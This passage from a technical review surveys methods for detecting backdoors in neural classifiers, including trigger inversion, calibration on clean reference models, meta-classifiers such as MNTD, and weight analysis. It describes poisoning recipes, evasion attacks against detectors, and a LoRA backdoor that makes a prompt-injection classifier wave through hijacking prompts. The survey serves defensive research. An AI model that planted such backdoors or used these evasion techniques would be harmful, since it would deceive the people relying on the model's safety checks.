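| MM-BD, traffic signs | 24% → 14% | 64% → 83% |
| MM-BD, TinyImageNet | 22% → 12% | 69% → 82% |

Unlike EX-RAY, which can only withdraw alarms, CSO raised the average detection rate in every row and usually lowered the false-alarm rate. The detection rates are low partly because Yang and colleagues poisoned as few training pictures as they could while keeping the backdoor effective. When they poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, MM-BD with CSO detected four of the stealthier attacks 88% to 100% of the time.

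The false-alarm rates with CSO are less impressive. Only PT-RED on TinyImageNet and MM-BD on CIFAR-10 were below a nominal 5%. PT-RED had raised no false alarms on TinyImageNet even without CSO, and MM-BD's two false alarms in 50 runs on ten models are weak evidence that its true rate is below 5%. *Neural Cleanse* still flagged 72% of the clean runs on TinyImageNet. CSO doesn't change the outlier tests, so the problems with the number of classes and the shape of the null distribution remain.

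The results also depend on the settings. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD with CSO raised false alarms in 30% of runs with one clean picture per class, 8% with five and 4% with ten. The rate was 16% with μ at 100 and 10% with μ at 800. Each class also needs its own mask. When Yang and colleagues used one mask for all classes, detection of a small patch with reduced collateral damage fell from 70% to 36%.

### Triggers built from the target class's own features

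If a detector discounts the features of the target class, an attacker can hide a trigger by building it from those features. A trigger can also share those features by accident. In one trojaned TrojAI model, the source and target signs differ mainly in having a red or a white border, and the trigger is a red polygon. EX-RAY found that the trigger shared many features with the difference between the two classes, and labeled the model clean.

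The losses in the EX-RAY table suggest how common such accidents are, but they include some models in which ABS had found only a natural trigger. A scanner still gets credit for flagging those models if they are trojaned. Suppose natural triggers set off ABS equally often in clean and trojaned models, whether or not it finds the planted trigger. On the round 2 polygons, where ABS flagged 39% of the clean models, it would then have found the planted trigger in about 240 of the 276 trojaned models and flagged another 14 because of natural triggers alone. EX-RAY would rightly discard about 13 of those 14. The other 43 of its 56 lost detections would be planted triggers that it mistook for natural ones, or 18% of the planted triggers ABS had found.

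The same calculation suggests another explanation for the largest loss, 30% on the round 3 filters. ABS flagged two thirds of the clean models in that test, so about 77 of its 213 detections would have been by chance, and EX-RAY would be expected to discard about 68 of those. It actually discarded 64 of the 213. The loss may therefore reflect ABS's failure to find the planted filters more than any overlap with the target class.

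There is no sign that TrojAI's organisers chose their polygons to resemble the target class, so an 18% loss probably reflects chance overlap and errors in the masks. Liu and colleagues also tested a deliberate attack, training a CIFAR-10 model with an extra term that made pictures with the trigger produce nearly the same internal activations as real pictures of the target class. ABS with EX-RAY still flagged the trojaned model at every attack strength that left a working classifier, but across that range the false-alarm rate on 20 clean models rose from zero to 65%. The clean models don't depend on the attack, so the team presumably had to loosen the settings to keep detecting the trojaned one. The strongest attack in that range also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice.

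Yang and colleagues attacked CSO more directly by using a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog". They blended random 8 × 8 pixel crops of the face into the training pictures at strengths from 20% to 80%. At the highest strength, the similarity between the features of triggered pictures and those of real dogs was 0.64, close to the 0.67 between real dog pictures. MM-BD with CSO still detected 90% of the backdoors, and all of them at strengths up to 50%.

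That result is surprisingly good, given that the attack targets the method's central assumption. One possible explanation is that the model also learned the pasted dog square's edges and unnatural position, which real dogs lack. The test covers only one target class and one face.

Attacks that shape the network's internal features during training were harder to detect. One trains the classifier against a second network that tries to tell triggered pictures from clean ones by their features. MM-BD alone detected none of these backdoors, and CSO raised the detection rate to 40%. Another attack, DRUPE, spreads the features of triggered pictures out among those of clean ones. CSO raised the detection rate for DRUPE from 4% to 60%. Both attacks require control over the training process, which a dishonest supplier has.

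UMD would probably treat the dog's face differently. A planted face that makes the model classify every other animal as a dog transfers well between source classes, so UMD would still count those class pairs as possible evidence of a backdoor. But it would be just as likely to flag a clean model in which a dog's face happens to have the same effect.

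## Setting the threshold on models known to be clean

A scan of one classifier can't show whether a dog's face normally has that effect, so the defender can compare that classifier with clean ones for the same task. The simplest way is to run the unchanged scanner on a number of these reference models and set the cutoff near the top of their scores. If most clean traffic-sign classifiers have an anomaly index of about 3 because one sign is easy to trigger, the cutoff will lie above 3. This way, the defender doesn't have to assume that trigger norms follow a normal or a Gamma distribution.

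The rule for choosing the cutoff uses only ranks. Suppose that the defender has n reference models, that higher scores are more suspicious, and that α is the false-alarm rate the defender will accept. The cutoff is the k-th smallest reference score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The scanner flags a model that scores above the cutoff. With 99 reference models and α = 0.05, k is 95, so four of the reference models themselves lie above the cutoff.

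The false-alarm rate is then at most α if the tested model, when clean, is exchangeable with the reference models. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the n + 1 models is equally likely, as it would be if they all came from one training recipe with different random seeds. The tested model's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, and only the top n + 1 − k places, a share of at most α, cause an alarm. There is no need to correct separately for the number of classes, because each reference score is already the most extreme result from the same number of labels.

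Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) write the same rule as a p-value in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. The p-value is (1 + m)/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean reference models and m is the number of those whose scores are at least as extreme as the tested model's. Its smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1), so a defender needs at least 19 clean models for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 99 for a rate of 1%. With fewer, the p-value can't get low enough to flag any model.

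### A separate standard for each label

The reference models can also show what is normal for each label. The anomaly index flagged the clean version of the invented ten-label classifier because its tenth label had a norm of 60. Suppose clean models for the same task give that label a mean norm of 58 with a standard deviation of 6. A norm of 60 is then ordinary, at 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. The backdoored version's norm of 20 is 6.3 standard deviations below it.

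The same comparison can catch a backdoor in a class that is normally hard to reach, even if the lowered norm looks ordinary beside the model's other labels. It also doesn't need the scanned model to have untouched labels, so in principle it can handle a classifier with two labels or one in which every label is a target. The anomaly index fails on both. Dividing each model's norms by their median first would remove differences in overall scale between models, but it would again hide an attack on every label.

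The defender applies the rank rule to a single score for each model, such as the largest number of standard deviations by which any label falls below its usual mean. The means and standard deviations should come from one group of reference models and the cutoff from another. If the same models were used for both, the cutoff would be too low, because a model that helped set a label's mean lies closer to that mean than a new model would. Bates and colleagues split their clean data this way, learning the score on one part and calibrating it on the rest.

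When there are few clean models, treating their estimated mean and standard deviation as exact understates the false positive rate. Even if a label's norms are exactly normally distributed, when both values are estimated from four models, a new clean model's norm falls more than two estimated standard deviations below the estimated mean 8.6% of the time, rather than 2.3%.

### How much a few clean models can show

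The rank rule's guarantee is an average over all the sets of reference models a defender might have drawn. A defender has only one set, and an unlucky set gives a cutoff that is too low for every later scan. Bates and colleagues use a known result to describe how much the false-alarm rate varies between sets. If the scores vary continuously, the rate for a fixed set of n reference models follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 19 models and α = 0.05, the average rate is 5%, but about 14% of defenders would get a rate above 10%.

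Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, give an example with a detector for backdoors in software agents that operate a screen. It calibrates on clean inputs instead of clean models, but the statistics are the same. The target false-alarm rate was 1%, and the measured rates averaged 0.6% to 0.8%. In the worst random split, the detector flagged 7 of 298 clean inputs (2.3%). Some of that excess may come from the small test set rather than the cutoff.

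A simpler calculation gives the most that a clean record can prove. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient has a certain side effect. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

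π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Clean models can replace the patients in this reasoning, with false alarms replacing the side effect. If the defender sets the cutoff at the highest score among n clean models, the average false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1), shown in the last column below.

| Clean models, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate | Average rate with the cutoff at the highest clean score |
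|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 53% | 20% |
| 14 | 19% | 6.7% |
| 59 | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The bound is one-sided, so it is lower than the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. For the five clean models in the original *Neural Cleanse* experiment, it is 45% instead of 52%.

This formula holds even when the defender chose the cutoff so that it would flag none of the n models, because the Beta distribution for a cutoff at the highest clean score gives exactly the same bound. The formula fails if the defender tries several scores on the same clean models and keeps the one that works best.

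Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, calibrated a detector on only four clean models. The models were LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes that adapt a language model to a task, which here was recognising prompts that try to hijack another language model. The backdoor made an adapter call such a prompt harmless if it began with a certain citation of an internet standard. The detector puts a range of phrases in front of hijacking prompts and measures how often each phrase makes the adapter call them harmless. The score is the highest of these rates minus their average.

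Lelle first set the cutoff by hand at 0.10. Replacing it with the highest score among the four clean adapters, 0.025, raised the detection rate from about 80% to 100% (30 of 30), even when the phrases did not include the trigger. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the clean maximum was 0.028 and the detector caught 25 of the 30. But Lelle notes that the absence of false alarms applies only to "these specific 4 adapters", not to clean adapters in general. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 53%.

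Lelle also tested 19 scores computed directly from the weights. The best one separated the same adapters perfectly, with clean scores from 1.024 to 1.052 (× 10⁻⁴) and poisoned scores from 1.062 (× 10⁻⁴) upwards. The gap between the groups is only about a third as wide as the range of the four clean scores, so a fifth clean adapter could easily land among the poisoned ones. Even the 53% bound doesn't apply to this score, because Lelle chose it from the 19 using the same adapters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses even fewer clean models, basing the cutoff for one family of language models on just one.

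### Calibrating on clean and poisoned models together

A defender who has poisoned models as well as clean ones can choose the cutoff that best separates them. The usual measure of separation is Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *CLIP-Inspector* includes an option that uses labelled models to choose the cutoff with the highest J.

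*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) uses J to test companies that train models for customers. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer, gives the company a dataset and a training recipe, and checks the model it gets back. The backdoors are semantic, meaning that the trigger is a whole category of unrelated images rather than a fixed pattern. A poisoned model might label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. Since there is no small trigger to find, the detector measures how much the model's behaviour differs from that of clean models.

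The authority trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. To compare two models, it runs them on the same pictures and computes one minus the cosine similarity of their raw outputs for each picture. In the recommended version, the distance between the models is the standard deviation of these values over all the pictures. A model's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool. The authority uses the cutoff with the highest J. If a range of cutoffs ties for the highest J, it uses the midpoint of the range, and if several ranges tie, it uses the highest midpoint.

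Berta and colleagues tested each of the 28 models with a cutoff based on the other 27. When they compared the models on the task's ordinary test pictures, J was 0.86 for normally trained CIFAR-10 and Imagenette models, or 26 correct verdicts out of 28. J was 1 for some pools of adversarially trained models. *EX-RAY* reached at most 0.21 on Imagenette, but it looks for triggers that these backdoors don't have. J was lower on other datasets, at 0.43 for dog breeds and 0.50 for faces, again with the task's ordinary test pictures.

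Berta and colleagues calculate that even a perfect result on 28 models gives a 95% lower limit of 0.80 for J, so the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed backdoors could add up to 20%. If 14 clean models produce no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate alone is still 19%. Once the pool was no longer very small, enlarging it to as many as 40 clean and 40 poisoned models hardly improved the average J. A few models are apparently enough to place a cutoff between two well-separated groups, but many more are needed to show that false alarms are rare.

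The pool also made it easy to detect attacks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once. Comparing models on test images gave a J of 1 for both normally and adversarially trained models. A competing detector that looks for outliers among a model's own classes scored 0.14 and 0.21. This supports the argument for judging a model against an outside standard, though the score here is a distance between models, not a trigger norm.

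Youden's J weights false alarms and missed backdoors equally and limits neither. Berta and colleagues point out that an authority that cares more about one of them can use another measure. The cutoff also depends on the poisoned models in the pool, and a real attacker may use a different method. The team simulated a provider that trains its backdoored model to imitate a clean model's outputs on ordinary pictures. In a test that mixed such models with simpler ones, J was 0.48 on ordinary test pictures, even with a pool of 180 models that included similar attacks. Using pictures generated to bring out a possible backdoor raised J to 0.72. If the cutoff is based only on clean models, a new attack can lower the detection rate but can't change the false-alarm rate.

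### Why not use the clean model instead?

Xiang and colleagues rule out clean reference models in UMD's threat model because a defender who had one could use it for the task. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to language-model detectors that need known clean models to set their thresholds or other settings. The objection is decisive for a buyer who can train a model as good as the supplier's, because a buyer who trained 19 clean models to check the purchased one could use any of the 19 instead.

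*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), by the same team as UMD and from the same year, repeats the objection but applies it only to accurate clean models. It assumes the defender has a small set of clean pictures, enough to train poor classifiers, called shadow models, but not good ones. For CIFAR-10, the team trained the shadow models on 5,000 pictures, whereas the models under test had the full training set of 50,000. A shadow model like this is too inaccurate to deploy in place of the supplier's, but it can still produce a reference score.

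CBD scores a classifier without searching for a trigger. It takes one correctly classified picture from each class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times and records the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to each label. It then averages each label's share over the pictures, and the largest average is the score. If a small trigger works reliably even under noise, ordinary pictures lie close to the region where the classifier outputs the target label, so noise pushes more of them into it, raising the score. The detector compares this score with those of up to 100 shadow models.

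Poorly trained clean models sometimes have very high scores, which would put the cutoff too high. CBD can therefore discard a fixed share of the highest reference scores as outliers. The table gives CBD's false-alarm rate followed by its detection rate, averaged over three kinds of trigger, at a nominal 5% with 100 shadow models.

| Detector | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
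| *Neural Cleanse* | 20%, 48% | 40%, 92% | 20%, 63% |
| CBD, all reference scores | 0%, 83% | 0%, 85% | 0%, 65% |
| CBD without the top 10% | 0%, 92% | 0%, 90% | 20%, 77% |
| CBD without the top 20% | 0%, 93% | 0%, 95% | 25%, 78% |

The two detectors use different scores, so calibration explains only part of the difference between them. The CBD rows show the effect of discarding scores more directly. If tested models resembled the shadow models, leaving out the top 20 of 100 scores would raise the false-alarm rate to about 25%, which is what happened on CIFAR-10. The other two datasets had no false alarms because well-trained clean models scored lower than the shadow models.

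Xiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on CBD's false-alarm rate. They assume that clean models under test tend to score no higher than the shadow models, and their measurements on four datasets support this assumption. The bound becomes loose when the defender discards many scores or has few shadow models. When the top 20% of scores are discarded, the bound that holds for 95% of reference sets is about 32% with 100 shadow models and 51% with ten, although the measured false-alarm rates were the same for both.

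A drawback of this answer to the objection is that a reference model too poor to deploy is also less likely to be exchangeable with the supplier's model. In CBD the mismatch mostly makes the detector more cautious, but that depends on the score CBD uses. A defender using trigger norms would have to find out whether poorly trained models are easier or harder to push into a class. If they are easier, their norms will be too small and the cutoff will miss backdoors, and if they are harder, the cutoff will raise false alarms.

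The other answer is that some people who scan models don't want to use them. In Berta and colleagues' setting, an authority wants to know whether a company is honest, and it can't learn that by training a good model of its own. The authority can afford full-quality reference models, which avoids the problem with poor ones. Berta and colleagues estimate that the pool costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, but the authority can reuse the cutoff for any number of companies as long as the test task remains secret. A store that distributes many models for the same task could spread the cost similarly.

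*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that when scans reuse the same reference scores, their p-values are dependent, because one unlucky reference set affects all of them. Suppose a store scans 1,000 clean models with a cutoff based on 19 reference models and α = 0.05. It would average 50 false alarms, but one in twenty stores using this procedure would have about 146 or more.

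The dependence between the p-values matters most when an auditor combines them to test whether a collection contains any backdoored model. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard method for doing this, raises too many false alarms. If the collection is three times as large as a large reference set, the test raises a false alarm about 20% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which requires smaller p-values when few models look suspicious, still limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

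That requirement is hard to meet with few reference models. With 19, no p-value can be below 1/20. If the store wants at most 10% of its alarms to be false on average, the procedure can't flag any of the 1,000 models unless at least 500 of them score above all 19 reference models. With 999 reference models, only ten would have to score above all of them. The store would need a separate set of reference models for each task, because the labels and their usual trigger norms differ between tasks.

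## Meta-classifiers trained on clean and trojaned shadow models

A defender who has trained hundreds of reference models can use them to train a meta-classifier, which learns how to score a model as well as where to set the cutoff. In the methods so far, a person chose the score, such as a trigger norm or a distance from clean models, and used the reference models only to decide how extreme a score had to be to count as suspicious. A meta-classifier takes a description of a whole model, often hundreds of numbers long, and outputs a single score for clean or trojaned. It learns how to weigh those numbers from models whose status the defender knows.

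Some trigger scanners also use a trained classifier. TopoTrigger, which SRI built for TrojAI, searches for several candidate triggers and describes each by its shape, colour, number of connected pieces and ability to change labels. A neural network trained on labelled models then uses these features to decide whether the scanned model has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues reported that accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Most of the detectors below don't use trigger inversion.

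### Jumbo learning

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known meta-classifier for detecting backdoors, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. They assume the defender has some clean images for the task, but too few to train a good classifier. In their experiments, the defender had 2% of each training set, which was 1,200 handwritten digits from MNIST and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. The attacker had half of each training set, with none of the defender's images among them.

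Clean shadow models are easy to make. The defender trains the same network on the same clean pictures many times, starting from different random weights. Trojaned shadow models are harder because the defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger. Xu and colleagues solve this with jumbo learning, which draws a new attack at random for every trojaned shadow model. Each attack changes a picture x into

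x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

and gives it the target label. The mask m is 1 for pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, t is the pattern, and α is its transparency, so the pattern is opaque when α is 0 and invisible when α is 1. *Neural Cleanse* uses a similar formula to search for a trigger, but here the defender draws the values instead of optimising them. For pictures, the draws work as follows:

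- **Mask:** with a probability of 20% it covers the whole picture, and otherwise it is a square of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels in a random place.
- **Pattern:** every pixel gets a random value between 0 and 1.
- **Transparency:** it lies between 0.8 and 0.95 for patterns that cover the whole picture. A square is opaque with a probability of 25% and otherwise has a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8.
- **Target label:** every class is equally likely.
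- **Poisoning ratio:** it lies between 5% and 50%.

The defender then copies that share of its clean pictures, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them the target label, adds them to the training set and trains a model on it. With 2,048 trojaned shadow models, these draws give about 410 models whose trigger is an opaque square, 410 with a faint pattern over the whole picture and 1,230 with a semi-transparent square.

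### Learning which pictures to show the model

MNTD describes a model by its outputs on k = 10 pictures, called queries. It joins these outputs into one list:

R(X) = [f(x₁) ‖ f(x₂) ‖ … ‖ f(x₁₀)]

A classifier with ten classes outputs ten numbers per query, so ten queries produce a list of 100 numbers. A two-layer neural network, META, turns the list into a score.

Ordinary pictures make poor queries because a trojaned model treats them almost exactly as a clean one does. MNTD therefore starts with ten pictures of random noise and optimises them together with the weights θ of the meta-classifier, to minimise

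Σᵢ L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is 1 if shadow model i is trojaned and 0 if it is clean, and L is the cross-entropy loss. At each step, the defender runs the queries through some shadow models, passes the outputs to the meta-classifier and compares the scores with the labels. The defender then computes how the loss changes with each meta-classifier weight and each query pixel, and adjusts the weights and pixels to reduce the loss. The shadow models stay fixed.

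Computing a pixel's effect requires the weights of the shadow models, which the defender has. The model under test only has to classify the ten finished queries, so MNTD can check it without its weights, even if the supplier offers it only as an online service. *Neural Cleanse* can't do this in its usual form. When Xu and colleagues left the queries as random noise and trained only the meta-classifier, the AUC dropped by as much as 30%.

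Researchers have since used optimised queries to predict other properties of a network, such as its training dataset or how well it generalises. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, found that even the basic method worked surprisingly well, but that the usual ways of learning the queries were ineffective. They instead generate all the queries with one shared linear network, which gives the queries more structure and reduces overfitting.

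### MNTD's results

Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models for each task, plus 256 of each for validation. They tested the meta-classifier on 256 clean target models and on 256 trojaned ones for each attack. The patch attack uses a small opaque trigger, and the blending attack mixes a faint pattern into the whole input. Jumbo learning covers both attacks, but the team made sure that the shadow and target models shared no exact attack setting. MNTD isn't limited to images, so they also tested it on spoken commands, household and business electricity records, and film reviews.

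The table gives the AUC for each task. The "clean only" column is for a version of MNTD trained only on clean shadow models.

| Task and attack | *Neural Cleanse* | MNTD, clean only | MNTD, clean and trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 92.43% | 61.63% | 99.77% |
| MNIST, blending | 89.94% | 50% or less | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 53.71% | 63.99% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, blending | 57.23% | 73.77% | 95.45% |
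| Spoken commands, patch | 91.21% | 87.45% | 99.90% |
| Spoken commands, blending | 96.68% | 85.91% | 99.83% |
| Electricity records, patch | not applicable | 94.36% | 98.10% |
| Electricity records, blending | not applicable | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Film reviews, added words | not applicable | 50% or less | 89.23% |

*Neural Cleanse* doesn't apply to the last three rows because those classifiers have only two classes. The full version of MNTD averages 97% and also does well on several kinds of attack that jumbo learning doesn't include.

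The CIFAR-10 patch row is surprising because *Neural Cleanse* is designed to find triggers like a small opaque square. However, the clean classifiers in this test averaged only 61% accuracy. Models this inaccurate may have several labels that are easy to reach with a small change to the image, which would make a planted trigger stand out less. MNTD also had an advantage because it was trained on about 410 models with the same kind of trigger. The result shows how much a good match between shadow and target models can help, but it probably overstates MNTD's advantage over *Neural Cleanse* on accurate classifiers.

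The shadow models were even less accurate than the targets. Clean shadow models averaged 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 95% on MNIST, compared with 61% and 98% for the clean targets. The meta-classifier therefore learned from models too inaccurate to deploy and still ranked the more accurate targets correctly. But Qiu and colleagues later found MNTD unreliable for judging a single model, despite its good AUC.

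MNTD also works with far fewer shadow models than the main experiment used. It worked well against patch attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 128 clean and 128 trojaned shadow models, and the AUC kept rising as Xu and colleagues added more.

An attacker who knows MNTD's queries and meta-classifier can defeat it by adding the meta-classifier's score to the trojaned model's training objective. In the experiments, this always worked and hardly affected the model's accuracy or the trigger's success. To counter this, the defender can draw the meta-classifier's weights at random, keep them secret and optimise only the queries. This version had an average AUC of 96% on ordinary attacks and 89% when the attacker trained against a random meta-classifier of their own. Against ordinary patch attacks on CIFAR-10, it reached 97%, five points more than the standard version. Much of what MNTD learns must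 therefore be in the queries, since a meta-classifier with random weights can classify the outputs almost as well as a trained one.

### Why trojaned examples helped so much

The version that uses only clean shadow models looks for a description that all of them share. It chooses the queries X, the weights θ and a boundary ρ to minimise

½ · ‖θ‖² + (1/ν) · average of max(0, ρ − META(Rᵢ(X); θ)) − ρ

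The last term pushes the boundary up, the middle term penalises clean models that score below it, and ν sets the balance between the two. A low-scoring model is suspicious because it differs from the clean ones.

Training on clean models alone worked almost perfectly on the electricity records but no better than guessing on the film reviews and on blended MNIST triggers. Xu and colleagues leave the reason for future work, but the learned queries may help explain the failures. On MNIST, the queries learned from clean models contain large shapes that resemble digits, while those learned with trojaned examples contain mostly small local patterns. A trojaned classifier handles digits normally because the attacker trained it to, so queries that resemble digits are unlikely to expose it.

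Even with good queries, a detector trained only on clean models can't learn which output differences indicate a backdoor. Suppose that the 100 outputs vary independently among clean models, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that a backdoor raises one particular output by 3. A detector that treats all outputs alike might add up their squared deviations. For clean models, this sum averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14. The backdoor raises the average by only 9, so the AUC is about 67%. A detector that has learned from trojaned examples to use only the affected output has an AUC of about 98%.

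Clean target models also differ from clean shadow models because they were trained on more data. A detector trained only on clean shadow models can't learn from them that this difference is harmless. Adding trojaned shadow models encourages the detector to rely on outputs that separate clean from trojaned models of the same quality, and these outputs are less likely to reflect accuracy alone.

CBD, the noise-based detector from the previous section, can work with only clean shadow models because its designers already knew which way a backdoor should move the score. The direction is also known for trigger norms, which a backdoor lowers. When nobody knows what to measure, trojaned shadow models can replace that knowledge, but they also tie the detector to the attacks the defender thought of.

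### Universal Litmus Patterns

In the same year, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) proposed much the same idea in *Universal Litmus Patterns*. They optimise M probe images z₁ to z_M, the litmus patterns, together with a classifier h, to minimise

Σₙ L(h(g(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M))), cₙ) + λ · Σₘ R(zₘ)

fₙ(zₘ) is the list of logits, the raw class scores that model n gives to pattern m, and cₙ is the model's label, clean or trojaned. The function g pools the logits of all the patterns. Kolouri and colleagues tried taking their average or maximum, but joining them into one list worked at least as well. The term R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns. During training, the team also switched off random units in the models so that the patterns would depend less on any one network.

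Unlike Xu and colleagues, Kolouri and colleagues trained their example models to nearly the best accuracy known for each task. A defender copying this would need either much more data than MNTD requires or a supplier of labelled models. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that the litmus patterns are learned from fixed square triggers, whereas jumbo learning varies the triggers' shape, size and transparency. Kolouri and colleagues designed 20 triggers by hand, using ten for the training models and the other ten for the test models. Each backdoor affected only one source class.

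The table gives the AUC with ten litmus patterns and with ten images of random noise. For MNIST and the traffic signs, half of the models were used for training and half for testing. For CIFAR-10, 800 were used for training and 200 for testing.

| Models | Total number, clean and trojaned | Random noise | Pairwise trigger search | Litmus patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,800 | 86% | 94% | 100% |
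| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59% | 59% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, VGG type | 2,000 | 54% | 74% | 90% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet type | 2,000 | 58% | not run | 96% |
| TinyImageNet | 2,000 | 54% | not run | 92% |

The noise column uses the same pooling and the same kind of classifier, so it shows how much optimising the images matters. The pairwise search is a variant of *Neural Cleanse* that is given the trigger size and searches every pair of source and target classes. It took about 30 minutes for one traffic-sign model, compared with 20 milliseconds for the litmus patterns, and was too slow to run on TinyImageNet.

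On MNIST, detection with five patterns stayed above 95% even when Kolouri and colleagues weakened the backdoors by lowering the ratio of poisoned to clean training pictures from 50% to 1%. Detection with random noise fell to almost 60%. They suggest that each pattern becomes a collection of many triggers, so a trojaned model will probably react to something in it. Since the test triggers were new, the patterns must have captured something the hand-made triggers have in common, such as small shapes with sharp edges.

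### Reading the weights

A defender who has the model's weights can use them to describe the model instead of querying it. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) first tested the idea that trojaned models might have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. For the ResNet classifiers in TrojAI's round 11, the average size of the weights separated clean from trojaned models no better than chance. But a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% accuracy on new models when given the weight size separately for each tensor (a block of weights, such as those of a single layer). The weights therefore contained evidence of the backdoor that the overall average did not show.

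Their main detector works with individual weights:

1. Subtract the weights of the public model from which the developers fine-tuned all the models, and rescale each tensor by its standard deviation.
2. Train a separate classifier on each tensor, and keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from trojaned models held out of the training.
3. Within these tensors, keep the 1,000 weights whose values, taken one at a time, have an AUC furthest from 50% in either direction.
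4. Train a logistic regression on these weights, which gives each a coefficient and adds up the results.

With so many weights and so few models, selecting weights this way always finds some that appear to separate clean models from trojaned ones. Round 11 supplied 288 training models of three architectures, or about 96 of each. If half of the 96 are trojaned, the AUC of a weight unrelated to backdoors varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 6 points. Among ten million such weights, about 1,000 would have an AUC above 73% or below 27% by chance. Only results on new models can show whether the detector has learned a real difference between clean and trojaned models.

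Those results varied widely between rounds. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 99% on round 11, compared with 96% for the best competing detector. On round 10, which involved object-detection models (models that locate objects in a picture), the method's AUC was 96%. On round 13, another object-detection round, it was 52%, close to chance, while another detector reached 93%.

The units of a hidden layer have no fixed order, so two networks can compute the same function with their units in different places, and the same position in the list of weights can mean different things. Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor mostly keep its order, but models trained from random weights have no shared order. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the values within each tensor, which discards their positions but makes the lists comparable. On models trained from scratch for a 2022 competition, sorting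 raised the AUC from 54% to 87% for MNIST, from 71% to 100% for CIFAR-10 and from 44% to 90% for traffic signs. Sorting tends to destroy useful information in fine-tuned models. One comparison on round 11 shows a drop from 100% to 80% for ResNets, but the same report gives 99% for a sorted version on the whole round, so the size of the loss is unclear.

Other TrojAI teams used summaries of the weights that don't depend on their order. The International Computer Science Institute's team computed the minimum, maximum, mean, various norms and singular values of each layer or channel, and trained random forests and similar classifiers on them. These classifiers' AUC ranged from 72% to 99% over seven rounds, none of which involved image classification. SRI designed neural networks whose output doesn't depend on the order of the units. On round 11, these reached an AUC of 68% with histograms of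 the weights, far below the linear method. The AUC rose to 90% when SRI instead used histograms of the gradients, which measure how sensitive the scanned model's loss on pictures with a candidate trigger is to each weight.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with a good reference set, and that trigger inversion was arguably more successful overall, especially as the models grew. In a large network, an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes. Weight analysis also gives a buyer only a probability to show the supplier, while trigger inversion can recover a trigger that the buyer can test on new pictures.

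### The newest comparison

The San Diego team's last-layer detector for TrojAI sums the weights leading to each class. In most image classifiers, the features entering this layer can't be negative, so larger weights raise a class's score for almost any picture. A backdoored model has to assign the target label to many different pictures that contain the trigger, so that label's sum should be unusually large. The detector checks for this with Dixon's Q-test, a test for a single outlier in a small sample.

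Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, show that this sign is often missing. Depending on the attack and the architecture, a backdoor may raise the target label's bias (a constant added to its score), or stretch one end of the label's weight distribution without raising the average. Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore calculates 62 indicators for each class, including the mean, spread and length of its weight vector, its bias, its similarity to the other classes, and several measures of how far each of these values is from the other classes' values.

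Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose which indicators to keep. DFBScanner averages the chosen indicators for each class to get a list s of scores. It flags the model if the cosine similarity between s and s̄, the average list from clean models of the same architecture and dataset, is below a cutoff λ. The class with the highest score is the suspected target label. Because s̄ has an entry for every class, the comparison accounts for classes that look a little unusual even in clean models. In the most accurate version, Yu and colleagues chose the indicators and the cutoff separately for each combination of architecture and dataset.

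An evaluation of DFBScanner compared it with seven other detectors on 210 clean and 1,200 backdoored models, covering four datasets and 12 architectures. It used labelled models to set the competing detectors' cutoffs. The comparison included BARBIE, a 2025 method that examines how the later layers separate the classes.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
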